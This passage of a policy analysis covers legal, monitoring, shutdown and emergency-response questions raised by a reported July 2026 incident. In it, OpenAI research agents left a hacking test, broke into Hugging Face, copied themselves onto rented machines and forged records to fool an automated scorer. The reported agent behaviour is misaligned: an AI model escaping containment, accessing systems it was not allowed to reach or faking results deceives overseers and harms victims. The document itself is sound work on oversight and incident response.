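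A civil claim for negligence would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care. The June 27 alert could matter here, because it is harder to call an escape unforeseeable after staff have seen agents moving through the company's own network. Victims may find it easier to sue over a defective product. A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product and doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. But it compensates only individuals, so it wouldn't help a company like Marlowe or Hugging Face.

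Lawmakers had begun to address loss of control before July. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites the term's use in California's Senate Bill 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a US Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. According to the paper, officials have to act without a shared, practical understanding of what the term means.

California's law shows why the definition matters. As enacted in 2025, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the July attack caused neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The July agents did forge records, but mainly to fool an automated scorer, so lawyers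 could dispute whether the clause applies. A law meant to provide early warning should clearly cover an attack like this one.

### Watching agents and switching them off

The most immediate safeguards are inside AI companies, and some already exist. OpenAI's products have an automatic reviewer that checks what agents do. When OpenAI ran it on records from July, it flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. This was another test in hindsight, but OpenAI already had the tool and could have used it in its research.

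Monitoring also helps only if someone has the authority and willingness to stop the work. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers decide in advance who must respond to a warning and practice the response. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff instead had to judge for themselves whether an AI's behavior in a hacking test had gone too far.

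OpenAI also recommends that companies continuously attack their own systems with AI agents to check that the defenses still hold. This would catch mistakes that people introduce when they change a system. But the July attack began as a hacking test, so companies that follow this advice will have to contain the testing agents as carefully as they would an intruder.

Shutting down a model can be slow even for a company that owns all the machines. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models. It then found another version still in light use and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI doesn't describe that version as doing any harm, but the delay shows that a company can overlook a version that is still running.

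An agent on rented machines is harder to stop, because the cloud provider has to know which customer's account to close. Providers can already close accounts, and model developers can cancel access keys. According to EconoTimes, the CNAS commentary proposes that the Commerce Department work with companies to identify computing resources around the world that self-copying agents could use, and that the government require stronger identity checks at services agents often use.

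Identifying the computers is the better of the two ideas. Capable models need scarce hardware, so investigators would know where to look first. The list of computers would also be useful to an attacker, so it would need strong protection. Identity checks would make it harder for an escaped agent to open an account, but not to steal one. Neither measure would do much against someone who deliberately runs an open-weight agent on their own hardware because, as the commentary notes, no outsider can force that person to keep the safeguards or the off switch.

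### Who would respond to an emergency

RAND found in 2025 that developers' safety policies had no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A threshold therefore has to be low enough to trigger a response while containment is still possible.

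Severity scales alone don't solve this. At Level 5 of the scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures no longer work. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to declare an emergency. A simple rule might work better, such as treating any unauthorized internet access by an agent as an emergency until someone explains it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to respond on May 26, more than six weeks before the attack. The rule would also produce many false alarms, which is a good reason to try it in exercises first.

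Several of the proposals would extend something that already exists:

| Response | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in laboratories | Developers' own monitors | Shared criteria for detecting loss of control |
| Shutdown | Developers' and providers' power over their own machines and accounts | Identifying computers that self-copying agents could use, and stronger identity checks |
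| Incident reporting | Rules for some serious incidents in California and the EU | Broader mandatory reporting |
| Emergency plans | Companies' own procedures | Agreed thresholds and regular joint exercises |
| Testing before release | A US government testing center | Legal authority and funding for it to test all major models |
| Government response | Police and cybersecurity agencies | A dedicated FBI unit and an AI threat center |

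Dooling, Hayum and Scharre want the FBI unit to detect and stop uncontrolled AI activity. They think a serious loss of control could be months rather than years away. Their best evidence for needing the unit is that, in the week of July 16, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had yet connected OpenAI's agents with the break-in. An office that received technical records from victims and AI companies might have made the connection sooner. But it would still have needed records from OpenAI, which didn't yet know it had anything to report.

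*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center a day before Hugging Face announced the break-in. A center that combines information from many sources could help with attribution, but it wouldn't necessarily have the power to seize a server or order a company to stop a test. The FBI can get warrants, so a unit that has to stop an agent would fit better there. The FBI's powers are much weaker abroad, where it would depend on other governments.

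Either body would need people who understand both AI and intrusions. The October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the government has to rebuild its expertise now. The need to rebuild is a serious obstacle to both proposals, since Congress can create a unit much faster than the unit can find experienced staff.
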